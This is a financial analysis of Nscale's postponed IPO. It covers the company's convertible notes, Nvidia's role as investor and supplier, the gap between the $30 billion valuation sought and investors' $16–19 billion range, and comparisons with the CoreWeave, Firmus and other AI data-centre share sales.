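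Stanciuc remarks that nobody has explained who benefits from the gap between $30 billion and the reported IPO target of $35 billion. On the plainest reading, the noteholders do. In the example, the conversion price stops at $25.50 while the IPO price rises to $35, so their effective discount grows from 15% to 27%. The parties must have thought in September that a valuation above $30 billion was possible, or they would have had no reason to negotiate over it, but this doesn't show that they expected one.

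The discount dilutes existing shareholders. If all $3.36 billion converted on the assumed terms and Nscale sold $3 billion of shares in the IPO, they would keep about 81% of the company at a $30 billion valuation, but only about 70% at $16 billion. Interest could increase the dilution if it also converts into shares. At an assumed annual rate of 8%, a six-month delay would add about 4% to the amount converted.

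Under the formula, noteholders' gain is the same at any IPO valuation below $30 billion, so they could prefer an early listing at a low valuation to a later one at a higher valuation. Current owners have more reason to wait for a better price.

The noteholders' gain is not guaranteed, however. If the share price fell by 15% during the 180-day lock-up, a noteholder in the example would break even.

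### What happens if there is no IPO

Until Nscale lists, the noteholders are its creditors and would rank ahead of shareholders in an insolvency. But the notes are unsecured, so a lender with a claim on a particular data centre or its chips would be paid first from the sale of that property.

Convertible notes usually have a repayment date. Many also convert, at a price agreed in advance, if the borrower is sold or raises new private capital before it lists. The reported terms of Nscale's notes do not cover these cases. They also include no deadline for the IPO, so there is no evidence that postponing it to March would trigger repayment.

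The right to repayment gives the noteholders limited protection. The full $3.36 billion is about eleven times Nscale's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, and if the company could not sell shares to the public, it would probably struggle to borrow the money elsewhere. The holders might then have to extend the notes or accept shares on new terms.

The delay also keeps a large debt on Nscale's books. If the $5.5 billion it owed at the end of September includes the $2.36 billion of notes, a completed IPO would remove about 43% of that debt without Nscale paying cash.

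### How far private prices can be trusted

The Series C price is still evidence of Nscale's value, because investors put money into the company at that price. Large investors can also usually ask for contracts, site plans and forecasts before they commit, so they may have known more about Nscale in March than the public could learn from its September filing.

But a private round needs only a few willing buyers. Nscale called its Series B "oversubscribed", meaning that investors wanted more shares than it was selling, but this gives no information about investors who looked and declined. Shareholders who become pessimistic about a listed company can sell and push the price down, whereas a private valuation doesn't change until the next deal. Nscale's is now nine months old.

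Private investors also often buy shares with special rights. A common one is a liquidation preference, which entitles holders to get their money back before ordinary shareholders are paid if the company is sold. Suppose investors paid $2 billion for 13.7% of a company in shares with this right, and the company later sold for $5 billion. A 13.7% stake in ordinary shares would bring them $685 million, but the preference would bring them $2 billion. Multiplying the price of such shares by the total number of shares therefore overstates what the ordinary ones are worth.

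The reports on Nscale's rounds do not describe these rights in enough detail to measure their effect. The rights normally disappear when a company lists, and Rijo reports that all Nscale's shares except Nvidia's will carry one vote each after the offering. Public investors would therefore be buying shares with fewer rights, and probably less value, than those many private investors bought.

### Nvidia as investor and supplier

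Several of Nscale's investors also do business with it. When Nokia joined the Series B, it announced a partnership to supply networking expertise, and Nscale said in the same announcement that it would expand its use of Dell equipment. Aker's chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, described the Series B investment and the joint venture together as a long-term commitment. Nvidia has the most extensive ties, as a shareholder, chip supplier and holder of Nscale's debt.

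Such investors are probably well informed. Nvidia sells to many AI cloud providers, so it can compare their orders, how quickly they install chips and perhaps how promptly they pay. Aker knows the Norwegian sites and their power supply. If Nscale were exaggerating its ability to build data centres, these companies would probably find out before a hedge fund did. Nvidia invested more after a year as a shareholder, which is some evidence that it had not found a fatal problem.

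The case against relying on them is that Nvidia can profit from the investment even if the shares do badly. Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia keeps 70 cents of each dollar of chip sales after the cost of making the chips. It invests $2 billion in Nscale, which spends it all on Nvidia chips. Nvidia earns $1.4 billion on the sale and still holds the notes. If the notes became worthless, Nvidia would have lost $600 million overall, while a hedge fund with the same investment would have lost $2 billion. Nvidia can therefore accept a price that a purely financial investor would refuse.

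This argument holds only if Nvidia would not otherwise have made the sale. If another customer would have bought the same chips at the same price, Nvidia gains nothing by financing Nscale's purchase and bears the same risk as any other investor. The argument is therefore weak while chips are scarce and much stronger if demand falls. Even in a shortage, Nvidia may want to keep more AI cloud providers in business so that it depends less on a few very large customers.

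Nvidia has done similar deals elsewhere. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia holds around $99 billion of shares in companies that buy its chips, and that in September it bought non-voting shares in SB Energy at 90% of their IPO price. Its $2 billion commitment to Nscale equals about 2% of those holdings. Nvidia has so many stakes in its customers that it does not need each one to be a good investment, and it may examine each price less closely than an investor with fewer holdings would.

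Nvidia's investment suggests that Nscale is a serious customer with usable sites, but it is weaker evidence of what the shares are worth. The roughly $1.36 billion from the other pre-IPO investors is a better measure of financial demand, because most of them have no known chips or equipment to sell to Nscale. Even these investors, though, chose a discounted note with a claim to repayment rather than ordinary shares at a fixed price, which Nscale will ask the public to buy.

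## The valuation sought, the valuation offered and the postponement

Nscale has never publicly named a valuation for its IPO. The figures in the press come from unnamed sources. According to them, the company wanted $30 billion or more, and in October some investors said $16 billion to $19 billion would be easier to sell. No one has reported a firm bid at either level.

### Where the figures come from

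Most articles about the price repeat one of a few original stories.

| Date (2026) | Original outlet | Figure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 August | Bloomberg | Up to $3 billion | Money Nscale hoped to raise |
| September | Apparently the Financial Times | Up to $35 billion | Valuation sought |
| 18 October | Bloomberg | About $30 billion | Valuation sought |
| 18 October | Bloomberg | $16 billion to $19 billion | Valuation some investors thought would sell |
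| 3 December | Bloomberg | More than $30 billion | Valuation managers had hoped for |

The Week used the $35 billion target in a headline on 27 September. Reuters still wrote of a "$35 billion" listing on 10 November, three weeks after Bloomberg's sources had put the target at about $30 billion.

The two targets may differ because Nscale lowered its target between September and October as the market weakened. The higher figure may also have been the top of a range, or one source may have quoted a pre-money valuation and the other a post-money one. Adding $3 billion of IPO proceeds to $30 billion gives $33 billion, which accounts for more than half the difference.

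The October range is easier to trace, although many articles that carry it cite only "reports". 张's *AI数据中心泡沫将近？* credits it to Bloomberg. 钛媒体's *消息称AI云厂商Nscale IPO估值目标遭投资者反对* (2026) gives the same figures without naming an outlet. It appeared at 7.18 a.m. Beijing time on 19 October, when it was still Sunday evening in New York, so the original story must have come out by 18 October there.

Bloomberg's sources said a group of investors thought the shares were more likely to sell at a valuation in that range. 钛媒体 adds that the investors had in mind the recent failed IPO of Firmus, an Australian AI data centre company. The accounts don't identify the investors or give their number or how many shares they might have bought, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence of demand is.

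The range is also an opinion about the market rather than an order, so an investor who says the shares would sell at a $19 billion valuation may still decline to buy them at that price.

### How far apart the two sides were

The investors' range was 37% to 47% below a target of $30 billion, and 46% to 54% below $35 billion. Headlines about Nscale having to halve its price are therefore roughly right for the bottom of the range but exaggerate the cut at the top.

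Nscale's Series C round valued the company at $14.6 billion in March. A $30 billion valuation would be about twice that. The $16 billion to $19 billion that investors offered in October would be 10% to 30% above the March valuation, so at first glance it would still give the March investors a profit.

But Nscale has raised $3.36 billion since then, counting Nvidia's last $1 billion. A company worth $14.6 billion that receives $3.36 billion in exchange for new shares should be worth about $18 billion, even if nothing else about it has changed:

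$14.6 billion + $3.36 billion = $17.96 billion

The investors' range runs from 11% below this sum to 6% above it. On this view, they gave Nscale almost no credit for anything it had done since March, including signing Anthropic.

This calculation assumes that the $14.6 billion is a post-money figure and that all of the $3.36 billion arrives and converts into shares, as the notes are meant to do when Nscale lists. It also assumes that the investors included those shares in their valuation. If they valued only the shares that existed before the notes convert, the simpler comparison with $14.6 billion is correct.

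The next table shows the profit or loss on shares bought in March under different readings of the valuation. The last two rows use the earlier example's hypothetical 15% discount for noteholders, who would receive shares worth about $3.95 billion for their $3.36 billion.

| What the IPO valuation covers | At $16 billion | At $19 billion | At $30 billion | Break-even valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
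| Only the shares that existed in March | +10% | +30% | +105% | $14.6 billion |
| Those shares, plus the notes converted without a discount | −13% | +7% | +82% | $18.0 billion |
| Those shares, plus the notes converted at a 15% discount | −17% | +3% | +78% | $18.6 billion |
| All of the above, plus $3 billion of new IPO shares | −38% | −17% | +58% | $21.6 billion |

The last row is closest to how the press will calculate Nscale's market value on its first day of trading, because that figure will include every share. If the October investors were valuing the company that way, even the top of their range would have meant a loss for anyone who bought in March. The first row, the most favorable, is the least realistic because the notes convert at the listing.

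Two other uncertainties could make the result worse for the March investors. If the $14.6 billion was a pre-money figure, every break-even valuation rises by $2 billion. If Nscale paid for Anyscale entirely in shares, those valuations rise by up to another $1.65 billion. Any discount the SAFE investors received would lower their own break-even valuation.

At $30 billion, by contrast, the March investors make a large profit in every row. Depending on how they were counting, the dispute could therefore decide whether they had a gain at all, as well as its size. A company's existing owners usually try hard to avoid listing below the last private price, because it makes their own accounts look worse and makes it harder to persuade employees and later investors that the shares only go up.

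Nscale's owners do not all have the same interests, however. Anyone who bought only in the Series B, at a valuation of about $3.1 billion, would still make a good profit at $16 billion. The noteholders' discount protects them across the whole disputed range. The Series C investors had the most to lose from accepting the lower figure, and Aker, which co-led that round, was also one of the largest shareholders.

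### Microsoft leaves Loughton

On the same Sunday as the valuation story, The Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out of a data centre that Nscale planned to build at Loughton in Essex. Microsoft had agreed in 2025 to lease computing capacity there, according to AFP's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). Ingham (2026) puts the project's cost at £2bn in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*.

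Wheatley reports that Nscale had planned to install 23,040 Nvidia chips at Loughton by the first quarter of 2027. The chips would have drawn 50 megawatts at first, with room to expand to 90. Grid officials then told the company they could not supply enough power until the 2030s.

The evidence that Microsoft left because of the power problem is limited, although 张 treats it as the direct trigger. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026) notes that Reuters gave no reason for the withdrawal and that Microsoft declined to comment. Microsoft may also have become more selective about renting computing power in general. 张 cites an earlier Bloomberg report that Microsoft turned down a $3 billion cloud contract with Oracle in June.

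Nscale told The Telegraph that its relationship with Microsoft remained "strong and long-term" and that the grid problem did not affect their other contracts. It said it was still committed to Loughton and was looking at other power sources and other British sites. There is some support for its description of the relationship. 杨 reports that in April Nscale agreed to add more than 30,000 chips to Microsoft's existing lease at Narvik in Norway, more than Microsoft gave up in Essex. Wheatley writes that the projects for Microsoft in Texas, Portugal and Norway were still believed to be on track.

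However, Loughton was the second Nscale site Microsoft had left in 2026. The first was Monarch, where it had commissioned 1.35 gigawatts in March, according to SiliconANGLE. That was 27 times Loughton's initial capacity. Nscale replaced Microsoft with Anthropic in Monarch's first building, but Microsoft was the only announced customer for Loughton, and a replacement would have the same trouble getting electricity.

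The direct financial loss is probably modest. Nscale had 461,000 chips active or under contract at the end of August, with contracts worth $103.4 billion, or about $224,000 a chip. At that average, Loughton's chips would account for about $5.2 billion, or 5% of the total. This estimate is rough because prices vary with chip type and contract length. Even so, $5 billion of revenue, spread over several years and before the cost of chips, power and buildings, cannot explain why investors wanted $11 billion to $14 billion off the price.

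Nscale's total contract value was $2.4 billion higher in November than at the end of August. Either new contracts had more than replaced the Loughton contract, or Nscale had not included it in the August total.

The withdrawal matters more for what it suggests about the rest of Nscale's plans, since investors have to guess how many of the other unfinished sites will be late. According to 张, another Norwegian site, at Glomfjord, is six months behind schedule after leaks in the cooling system, trouble with local rules, construction delays and a fire. Nscale had planned 30 megawatts there and had 6.4 running.

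Nscale has promised Anthropic about 460 megawatts at a single campus, on terms that may let Anthropic leave if the work is late. Nscale's difficulties with 30 megawatts are among the few pieces of evidence about how that project will go, though these sites are small and the company may learn from leaks and fires at a first large project.

### From the October dispute to the December report

On 18 October, a month after its public filing, Nscale had not begun its roadshow and was still answering SEC comments. 张 notes that the compulsory waiting period after the filing had long passed, so the company could otherwise have started selling. People involved told Bloomberg that talks were continuing and they had made no final decision.

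On 10 November The Telegraph reported a possible delay, and on 3 December Bloomberg reported the postponement. According to 东方财富网's account of the Bloomberg story, people familiar with the matter said that Justin Osofsky, Nscale's chief operating officer, had slowed hiring and intended to keep it slow until the IPO was complete.

Slower hiring saves very little by the standards of a data centre company, which weakens the obvious explanation that Nscale is short of cash. Nscale spent $51.3 million on product and technology in the first half of the year, and it needs at least $30 billion for the Anthropic campus. Stopping all product and technology spending for a year would save about a third of one per cent of that sum. A cash shortage would, however, fit with Nscale's admission in November that it would need more money in 2027.

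The slowdown may therefore have another purpose. A company about to publish its accounts has a reason to keep operating costs down, and managers who don't know when new money will arrive have a reason to avoid permanent commitments. Either would explain why Osofsky tied the slowdown to the IPO. The slowdown is a sign of caution, but it's poor evidence that Nscale is close to running out of money. It is also awkward because Nscale has to build much faster than it has so far, although the reports don't specify which jobs are affected.

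### Why the sale was put off

The press has offered several reasons for the delay. 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) attributes it to wavering investor confidence in AI infrastructure and to construction problems in Britain and Norway. Other possible reasons are the gap between the valuation sought and the valuation offered, and the unfinished SEC review.

The unfinished SEC review was enough to stop Nscale from selling shares in October at any price. But the review was not unusually slow. Andersen took about twelve weeks from its public filing to the exchange's certificate, and Nscale was eleven weeks past its public filing when Bloomberg reported the delay. If the review were the only problem, Nscale could reasonably have hoped to sell shares in December or January, and there would have been little reason to discuss March.

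The SEC publishes its comment letters only after a review ends, so outsiders do not know what its staff asked. They may have asked about ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. According to 张, the Financial Times reported that Nscale had played down its relationship with ByteDance in its offering materials, although ByteDance provided nearly three-quarters of Nscale's sales in 2025.

A related explanation for the postponement, which has had less attention, is the age of Nscale's accounts. US rules generally prevent a domestic company from going public on accounts more than about four and a half months old. If Nscale comes under this rule, as its use of Form S-1 suggests, its June accounts became too old in mid-November. It would then have needed full accounts to the end of September, and on 12 November it had not finished closing its books for that quarter.

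The September accounts would in turn become too old in mid-February, when a new applicant needs audited figures for the whole year. A company that misses December therefore has only January and early February to list before it must wait for its auditors. March would be a sensible date after that. These deadlines may explain why a delay of a few weeks turned into one of several months, though not why Nscale missed its first opportunity.

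The timing makes project setbacks a less likely explanation. Data Centre Review reported delays to Loughton's grid connection in August, when Nscale was still aiming for an IPO as early as September. The company and its banks knew about the delays and went ahead with the public filing. Microsoft's departure became public on the same day as the investors' lower range, so it could not have influenced their figures unless they had heard about it in advance. The investors reportedly cited Firmus as the reason for their range.

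Falling markets are a better explanation. Shares of AI companies fell sharply in the week before the October reports. 东方财富网 notes that investors sold the listed AI cloud providers CoreWeave and Nebius heavily again in November, when the first stories about a delay appeared. When shares in established rivals get cheaper, investors will want to pay less for Nscale too.

Even so, the listing was first delayed before the worst of the fall. In August, Bloomberg's sources expected an IPO as early as September. But the 15-day wait after the public filing ruled out a September listing and made it hard to set a price much before 10 October. That date fell within days of the collapse of Firmus's IPO.

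Weak markets were probably the main cause of the price gap, so the two are parts of one explanation for the postponement. The gap was public more than three weeks before the first report of a possible delay, and it would have given Nscale a reason to wait even after the SEC had finished its review. It did not force a delay, since Nscale could have listed at $19 billion if the investors were right about demand. But Nscale had $3.58 billion in cash at the end of September, much of it from the pre-IPO round, and could afford to refuse that valuation.

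Waiting may also improve the company's case. 张 calculates that $30 billion was about 107 times Nscale's annualized revenue for the first half of the year, and that the investors' range was 57 to 68 times. Revenue then grew, and by the third quarter the same valuations were about 45 times and 24 to 28 times the annualized figure. If revenue rose by another 60% in the fourth quarter, Nscale could ask for $30 billion by March at about 28 times annualized revenue, the same multiple that $19 billion represented in the third quarter.

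Investors may not see it this way. A few hundred million dollars of extra revenue is little evidence that Nscale can finance and finish Monarch. The multiples they accept may also fall further before March.

The postponement also delays funding. People familiar with the plans said in December that an IPO would raise money and give Nscale access to more kinds of lenders. Nscale expects to deliver up to 2 gigawatts at Monarch by the first half of 2028. If it lists in March 2027, it will have at most fifteen months from the share sale to the end of that period, and it would have to order much of the equipment before then.

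Nscale most likely postponed the listing because it did not want to sell at the price investors had in mind and had enough money to wait. The SEC review and the age of its accounts limited its choice of dates. The setbacks at Loughton and Glomfjord weakened its argument for a higher price, but the timing makes them unlikely to be the main cause.

### What Nscale says

Nscale has replied in detail about Loughton but has said hardly anything about its valuation. Readers can infer little from this, because US law restricts what a company may say about an offering while its registration statement is under review, and a careless remark about the shares' value could cause a further delay.

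Josh Payne, the founder and chief executive, has said that Nscale has enough capital to stay private. Saying so can help Nscale negotiate a higher price, because investors will offer less to a company that has to sell. The claim is hard to verify, since how much capital is enough depends on how much Nscale intends to build.

Payne may well be right about the business as it stands. The company's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $837.5 million, including some non-cash charges. At that rate, $3.58 billion would last more than three years if Nscale bought no more chips and constructed no more buildings.

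But Nscale has promised its customers a different business, and it conceded in its November amendment that it would need additional capital. The amendment deserves more weight than a chief executive's remark because it carries legal liability.

The two statements are compatible if Payne meant that Nscale could raise the extra capital privately. It has raised private capital before, but the pre-IPO investors mostly bought notes designed to convert into shares at an IPO. Investors might ask for much harder terms if Nscale told them it no longer planned one. 张 suggests private money as Nscale's main alternative to accepting a lower price, but doubts that the company would find it easy to raise.

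### How far to trust the sources

Everyone negotiating a price has a reason to talk to reporters. A fund that hopes to buy Nscale's shares gains if other funds think $19 billion is expensive. An adviser who wants the company to accept a lower valuation may find it easier to let the owners read about investors' doubts in the press. In September, before there was any public resistance to the price, the company's side had the opposite interest, because a target of $35 billion makes $30 billion look moderate.

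This is a problem even if both figures are accurate. Other investors in October may have thought $25 billion was fair and had no reason to say so. Bloomberg's sources described "a group", and readers can't tell whether its members were typical.

Reporting what investors are willing to pay can also change what they offer. An investor who reads that others want to pay $16 billion to $19 billion is unlikely to offer $30 billion, even if they would have considered it the week before. The October story may therefore have moved offers closer to the range it reported.

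The valuation range appeared in English, German and Chinese coverage, but that adds little evidence for it if all of those articles rely on the same Bloomberg story. Bloomberg repeated the range in December, which suggests that its reporters still trusted it.

A better test is to compare earlier stories from unnamed sources about Nscale with what happened next.

| What sources told the press in 2026 | What happened |
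|---|---|
| January: Nscale was in talks to raise about $2 billion | It announced a $2 billion round in March, including $433 million received in 2025 |
| February: Nscale had hired Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan for an IPO | Both banks appeared in the September filing |
| August: an IPO could come as soon as September | Nscale filed publicly in September and sold no shares |
| Early September: Nscale was seeking about $3.5 billion before its IPO | It announced $3.36 billion three weeks later |
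| October: Microsoft had left the Loughton project | Nscale responded without denying it |

The sources were reliable about sums of money and who was involved, but too optimistic about the date of the IPO. That is a reason to treat March 2027 as a plan that could easily move, as Bloomberg's sources themselves said.

None of these earlier stories tested a claimed valuation, so they support the October figures only indirectly. Several people know how much a company has raised or which bank it has hired, and those facts soon become public, whereas the price an investor would pay for shares not yet on sale is an intention that can change after a bad week in the market or a good meeting with the company. The reports are fairly strong evidence that Nscale and some large investors were more than $10 billion apart in October, but much weaker evidence of the price at which the shares would have sold.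 No new figures have been reported since the November amendment, which gave investors another quarter's revenue to consider.

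## How other AI computing companies' share sales went

Nscale has not yet tested its price on public investors, but a few similar companies have tested theirs. The AI cloud provider CoreWeave cut its price sharply to complete its IPO in March 2025, and its shares then more than quadrupled in three months. Firmus, an Australian company much like Nscale, set a price in October 2026 but withdrew its offering because it could not find enough buyers at that price. Several other data centre and chip companies went public during 2026, with very mixed results.

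### Firmus sets a price and withdraws

Firmus Technologies started as a bitcoin miner in 2019 and moved into AI in 2024. It buys Nvidia chips and rents them out on long take-or-pay contracts, and Nvidia is a shareholder. *What Does Firmus Do?* (Sean, 2026) cites company accounts showing revenue of $50.8 million and a loss of $68.2 million for the year to June 2026. Firmus had 46 megawatts running and about 865 more under construction or planned in Tasmania, Indonesia and Malaysia.

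Firmus's customers include Meta and OpenAI. Meta uses the larger of Firmus's two working sites, which has 42 megawatts in a Melbourne building owned by CDC Data Centres. In April, most of Firmus's $9.1 billion revenue pipeline came from two customers, according to The Australian Financial Review's *Firmus Talks Up Data Centre Sale-and-Leasebacks in IPO Pitch* (2026). Later totals conflict. Sean found $19.4 billion of future contracts in the directors' letter in the annual accounts, while the offer document reportedly claimed $72.8 billion. The larger figure may include less certain contracts, but a buyer would have needed to know which total to use when valuing the company.

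Firmus's valuation had risen quickly from A$1.85 billion (about US$1.3 billion) in October 2025, according to Information Age's *Australian data centre company Firmus scraps ASX float* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia-backed Firmus raises $505M at $5.5B valuation ahead of ASX IPO* (2026) reported that the company raised $505 million in April at a valuation of $5.5 billion. In August, Nvidia, Blackstone and the trading firm Jane Street backed another round at about $10.5 billion. The planned share sale also grew, from $2 billion in April to as much as $5 billion by mid-September, according to Dina's *Firmus seeks $5bn in its ASX float at a $10.5bn value* (2026).

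At the start of October, Firmus priced its shares at A$11. It wanted to raise A$7.1 billion (US$5 billion) on the Australian Securities Exchange at a valuation of A$43.7 billion (about US$31 billion), almost exactly what Nscale was reportedly seeking at the time. Excluding the new money, Firmus's valuation was about 2.4 times the August figure. The valuation was also about 600 times its annual revenue.

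Firmus withdrew its share sale on Friday 9 October, two weeks before it was due to list. On Tuesday, CDC's founder, Greg Boorer, had said that his company had abandoned a partnership with Firmus to build 1.6 gigawatts of data centres around Australia because the two sides were "misaligned". Firmus's chief executive, Oliver Curtis, replied that they had agreed to end it earlier in the year. By Wednesday night the banks were considering a price of A$9, and on Thursday newspapers reported A$8.25. Shares in Maas Group, a listed supplier that owns 3.2% of Firmus, fell more than 20% that day, according to The Queenslander's *Hero to zero* (2026).

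In its statement, the company blamed market volatility and said the available terms "would not appropriately reflect the strength of the Company's business". It said it would look for private capital and consider other public and private options.

Volatility is at best a partial explanation, because Firmus had chosen its price only the week before. The wording also implies that the board refused terms on which the offer could have gone ahead. If Firmus could really have sold shares at A$8.25, it would have been worth about US$23 billion with the same number of shares, still more than twice its August valuation. The simplest explanation is that Firmus asked for too much. The CDC news made this worse by reminding investors how easily a large building plan can disappear. CDC was also the landlord for most of the capacity Firmus had running.

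Critics also pointed out that Firmus had built only a fraction of its planned sites, that its Tasmanian projects faced local opposition, and that Curtis, who owns 13.3% of the company, served a year in prison after a conviction for insider trading a decade ago. Private investors knew about the conviction when they bought in August, so it can't explain the weak demand in October, although public investors may have cared about it more.

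The banks' optimism about Firmus proved misplaced. Morgan Stanley, one of the four lead managers, had suggested that the company could be worth $65 billion to $90 billion, and Information Age notes that the underwriters and brokers had claimed demand well above the size of the offer. Firmus also planned to reserve half the shares for existing investors, according to iTnews' *Australia's Firmus to allocate half of IPO to existing investors*. If those investors had taken their half, new investors would have needed to buy only about $2.5 billion of shares.

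Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan worked on the Firmus sale and are also lead banks for Nscale. So just before the dispute over Nscale's valuation became public, they knew much more than the press about what large investors had said about Firmus. That may have made them more cautious about Nscale's price, though no one has reported this.

Firmus still has to pay for the $8.3 billion of chips it has committed to buying for its site at Batam in Indonesia, with up to $550 million in prepayments due by December. It has a $10 billion loan facility led by Blackstone, but Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised Firmus on the loan, says the money is for Melbourne and other Australian sites. Some investors were entitled to bonus shares if Firmus had not listed by 30 November. Nscale appears to be in a more comfortable position because of its cash, and it has no known penalty for listing late.

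### CoreWeave cuts its price and sells

CoreWeave first planned to sell 49 million shares at $47 to $55 each, which would have raised up to $2.7 billion. On 27 March 2025 it sold 37.5 million shares at $40 and raised $1.5 billion. The price was 15% below the bottom of the range, and the proceeds were 40% less than the original plan would have raised at the midpoint of the range.

Even this reduced sale relied on Nvidia, which ordered $250 million of shares, a sixth of the total. Because Nvidia paid the same $40 a share as everyone else, its order was better evidence of the value of CoreWeave's shares than its discounted notes are of the value of Nscale's. But Nvidia also had a reason to support CoreWeave, which was a large buyer of its chips.

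CoreWeave's shares opened at $39 and closed their first day at $40. They fell to about $37 the following Monday, then rose to about $183 by 20 June. During that rise, CoreWeave reported first-quarter revenue of $982 million, five times the figure a year earlier, and OpenAI agreed to buy up to $4 billion more computing power. The shares then lost about a third of their value in a few days in August 2025, around the time the lock-up ended.

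At $40 a share, CoreWeave was worth about $23 billion, counting options and similar rights, roughly the same as in a private share sale in November 2024. CoreWeave's owners therefore accepted no gain on the last private valuation, whereas Firmus's owners refused a valuation that offered them a large gain.

CoreWeave's experience supports the case for Nscale accepting a low price. A company that sells only a small stake loses little by pricing it low, and its existing owners keep most of any later rise in value. If CoreWeave had insisted on $47 a share, it might not have listed.

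Investors tend to remember CoreWeave because its shares rose so far after the March 2025 offering. Nobody could have known that at the time, and even a low offering price can be more than the shares are worth.

### The other offerings of 2026

The table covers the AI cloud and data centre companies that priced, withdrew or postponed an IPO in 2026, with CoreWeave for comparison. It includes Cerebras, which mainly makes AI chips but also sells computing power. Dashes mark missing figures, and amounts are in US dollars unless marked A$.

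| Company | Date | Price range | Offering price | Sum raised | Valuation | Revenue | Net result | First-day move | Later price against offering price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | March 2025 | $47–$55 | $40 | $1.5 billion | $23 billion | $1.9 billion (2024) | −$863 million | 0% | More than four times as high in June 2025 |
| Cerebras | May 2026 | – | – | $5.6 billion | $55 billion | – | Loss | – | – |
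| Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust | May 2026 | $20 planned | – | $2 billion | – | – | – | – | – |
| Csquare | July 2026 | $23–$27 | $21 | $1.05 billion | $3.25 billion | $270.5 million (first quarter) | −$66 million | −1.6% | −18.7% |
| Ionic Digital | July 2026 | – | – | – | $2.4 billion | – | – | – | – |
| QumulusAI | July 2026 | – | – | – | $0.5 billion | – | – | – | – |
| Firmus | Withdrawn October 2026 | A$11, fixed | None | None; $5 billion sought | $31 billion sought | $50.8 million (year to June) | −$68.2 million | None | None |
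| Nscale | Postponed December 2026 | None | None | None; up to $3 billion sought | $30 billion or more sought | $307.5 million (nine months) | −$1.69 billion | None | None |

Cerebras had the best reception. It planned to raise $3.4 billion at a market value of $34.7 billion, according to Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Week Ahead* (2026). A week later it had raised $5.6 billion at a value of $55 billion, according to the firm's *US IPO Weekly Winners & Losers* (2026). Like Nscale, Cerebras was losing money and relied on long agreements with a few large customers, in its case including OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business. But Cerebras designs its own chip, whereas Nscale rents out chips that its rivals can also buy, so investors had a reason to value the two companies differently.

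The Blackstone trust was set up to buy newly built data centres used by the largest technology companies, so its shareholders would mostly avoid the risk that a building is never finished. Because that is the main risk in Nscale's shares, demand for the trust is poor evidence of demand for Nscale's shares.

Csquare is a more useful comparison, although its business is older and steadier. It runs more than 60 data centres in North America and Britain and rents space in them to about 1,700 customers. It hoped to raise $1.35 billion at a valuation of nearly $4.2 billion, but both figures ended up about a fifth lower, according to The Real Deal's *Brookfield-backed CSquare’s IPO missed target by $300M* (2026). Its banks also had an option to buy 7.5 million more shares, which would bring the total raised to $1.21 billion if they used it in full (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

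Smith (2026), who runs the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital, blamed Csquare's debt and continuing losses, and noted that its closest rivals paid a dividend. Csquare also sold its shares in a bad week, when CoreWeave's fell 17.6%. Buyers lost money despite the discount. Renaissance Capital's *Csquare* gives a later price of $17.08, and Stock Analysis' *Csquare, Inc. (CSQR)* shows that the shares had at some point traded as low as $12.30.

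Renaissance Capital's *AI IPO Tracker* lists Ionic Digital and QumulusAI as priced in July, at valuations far below Nscale's. The entries include no price range or first-day result, so we cannot judge from them whether investors were keen or reluctant.

Other companies had not yet priced their shares. By November, the data centre operator DayOne and the energy developer SB Energy had both filed for IPOs, according to Renaissance Capital's *Track AI IPOs*. The AI cloud provider Lambda seems to have delayed its listing by about a year. Sacra's *Lambda's IPO* gave a target of the first half of 2026, but The Next Web's *Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO* put the listing in 2027, after a private round valuing the company at $12 billion or more. Its rival Crusoe was still in preliminary talks in August, according to Channel Insider's *Crusoe Eyes IPO as AI Infrastructure Providers Seek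 More Capital*.

These delays may have had causes other than weak investor demand. In May, the month of the Cerebras sale, ION Analytics' *Public equity demand for AI data centers is real* found strong demand for AI cloud shares. It attributed the shortage of IPOs to the companies, which had plenty of private money and complicated structures to simplify. After Firmus, it is harder to believe that a company could list whenever it liked at the price it wanted.

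### Do capacity, customers or timing explain the results?

CoreWeave had a much larger share of its capacity running than Firmus did. When CoreWeave listed, it had about 360 megawatts in use out of 1.3 gigawatts under contract, or 28%. Firmus had about 5% of its running and planned capacity in use. Nscale is much closer to Firmus, with about 5% of its chips deployed in September.

Working sites may help a company complete a share sale without getting it the valuation it wants. Investors in CoreWeave could check whether it had delivered similar projects before, while investors in Firmus had to take most of the plan on trust. But Csquare had to cut its price despite having dozens of working data centres.

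Reliance on a few customers explains less, because it doesn't distinguish the sales that succeeded from those that failed. CoreWeave completed its IPO even though Microsoft provided 62% of its revenue in 2024. Cerebras, which had a few very large customers, sold more shares than planned, while Csquare had 1,700 customers and fell short. Investors may still dislike such reliance and pay less because of it, but a contract with Microsoft or OpenAI is also a selling point, so depending on a large customer can raise or lower the price.

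Timing fits the 2026 cases better. Cerebras sold shares in May and beat its target, Csquare sold at a discount during the July sell-off, and Firmus failed in October. Nscale had planned to list next. CoreWeave is a partial exception because it listed successfully in a weak market, though only after cutting its price.

A company's asking price matters at least as much as any of these. CoreWeave sold shares at a valuation of about 12 times its previous year's revenue, and Csquare at about 3 times, ignoring Csquare's debt. Firmus sought about 600 times. Nscale's revenue for the year to September was about $319 million, so a $30 billion valuation would be 94 times revenue. Even the investors' lower October range, at 50 to 60 times, was generous compared with CoreWeave and Csquare.

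Nscale could fairly argue that last year's revenue is a poor measure of a company growing this fast. It looks much cheaper when its valuation is compared with its signed contracts. CoreWeave's valuation was about 85% of its $27 billion in contracts, which included an $11.9 billion agreement with OpenAI signed shortly before the IPO. A $30 billion valuation would be 28% of Nscale's contract total, although the two companies count contracts slightly differently.

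From these cases, I think that a loss-making company can sell its shares if it has substantial running capacity or accepts a large enough price cut, and that CoreWeave needed both. But this is a guess from a handful of companies, and the explanations overlap. Firmus had little running capacity, asked for a very high price and tried to sell when investors were nervous, so almost any theory would explain its failure. To separate the explanations, we would need to compare Firmus with a company that had the same sites and contracts but had tried to list in May.

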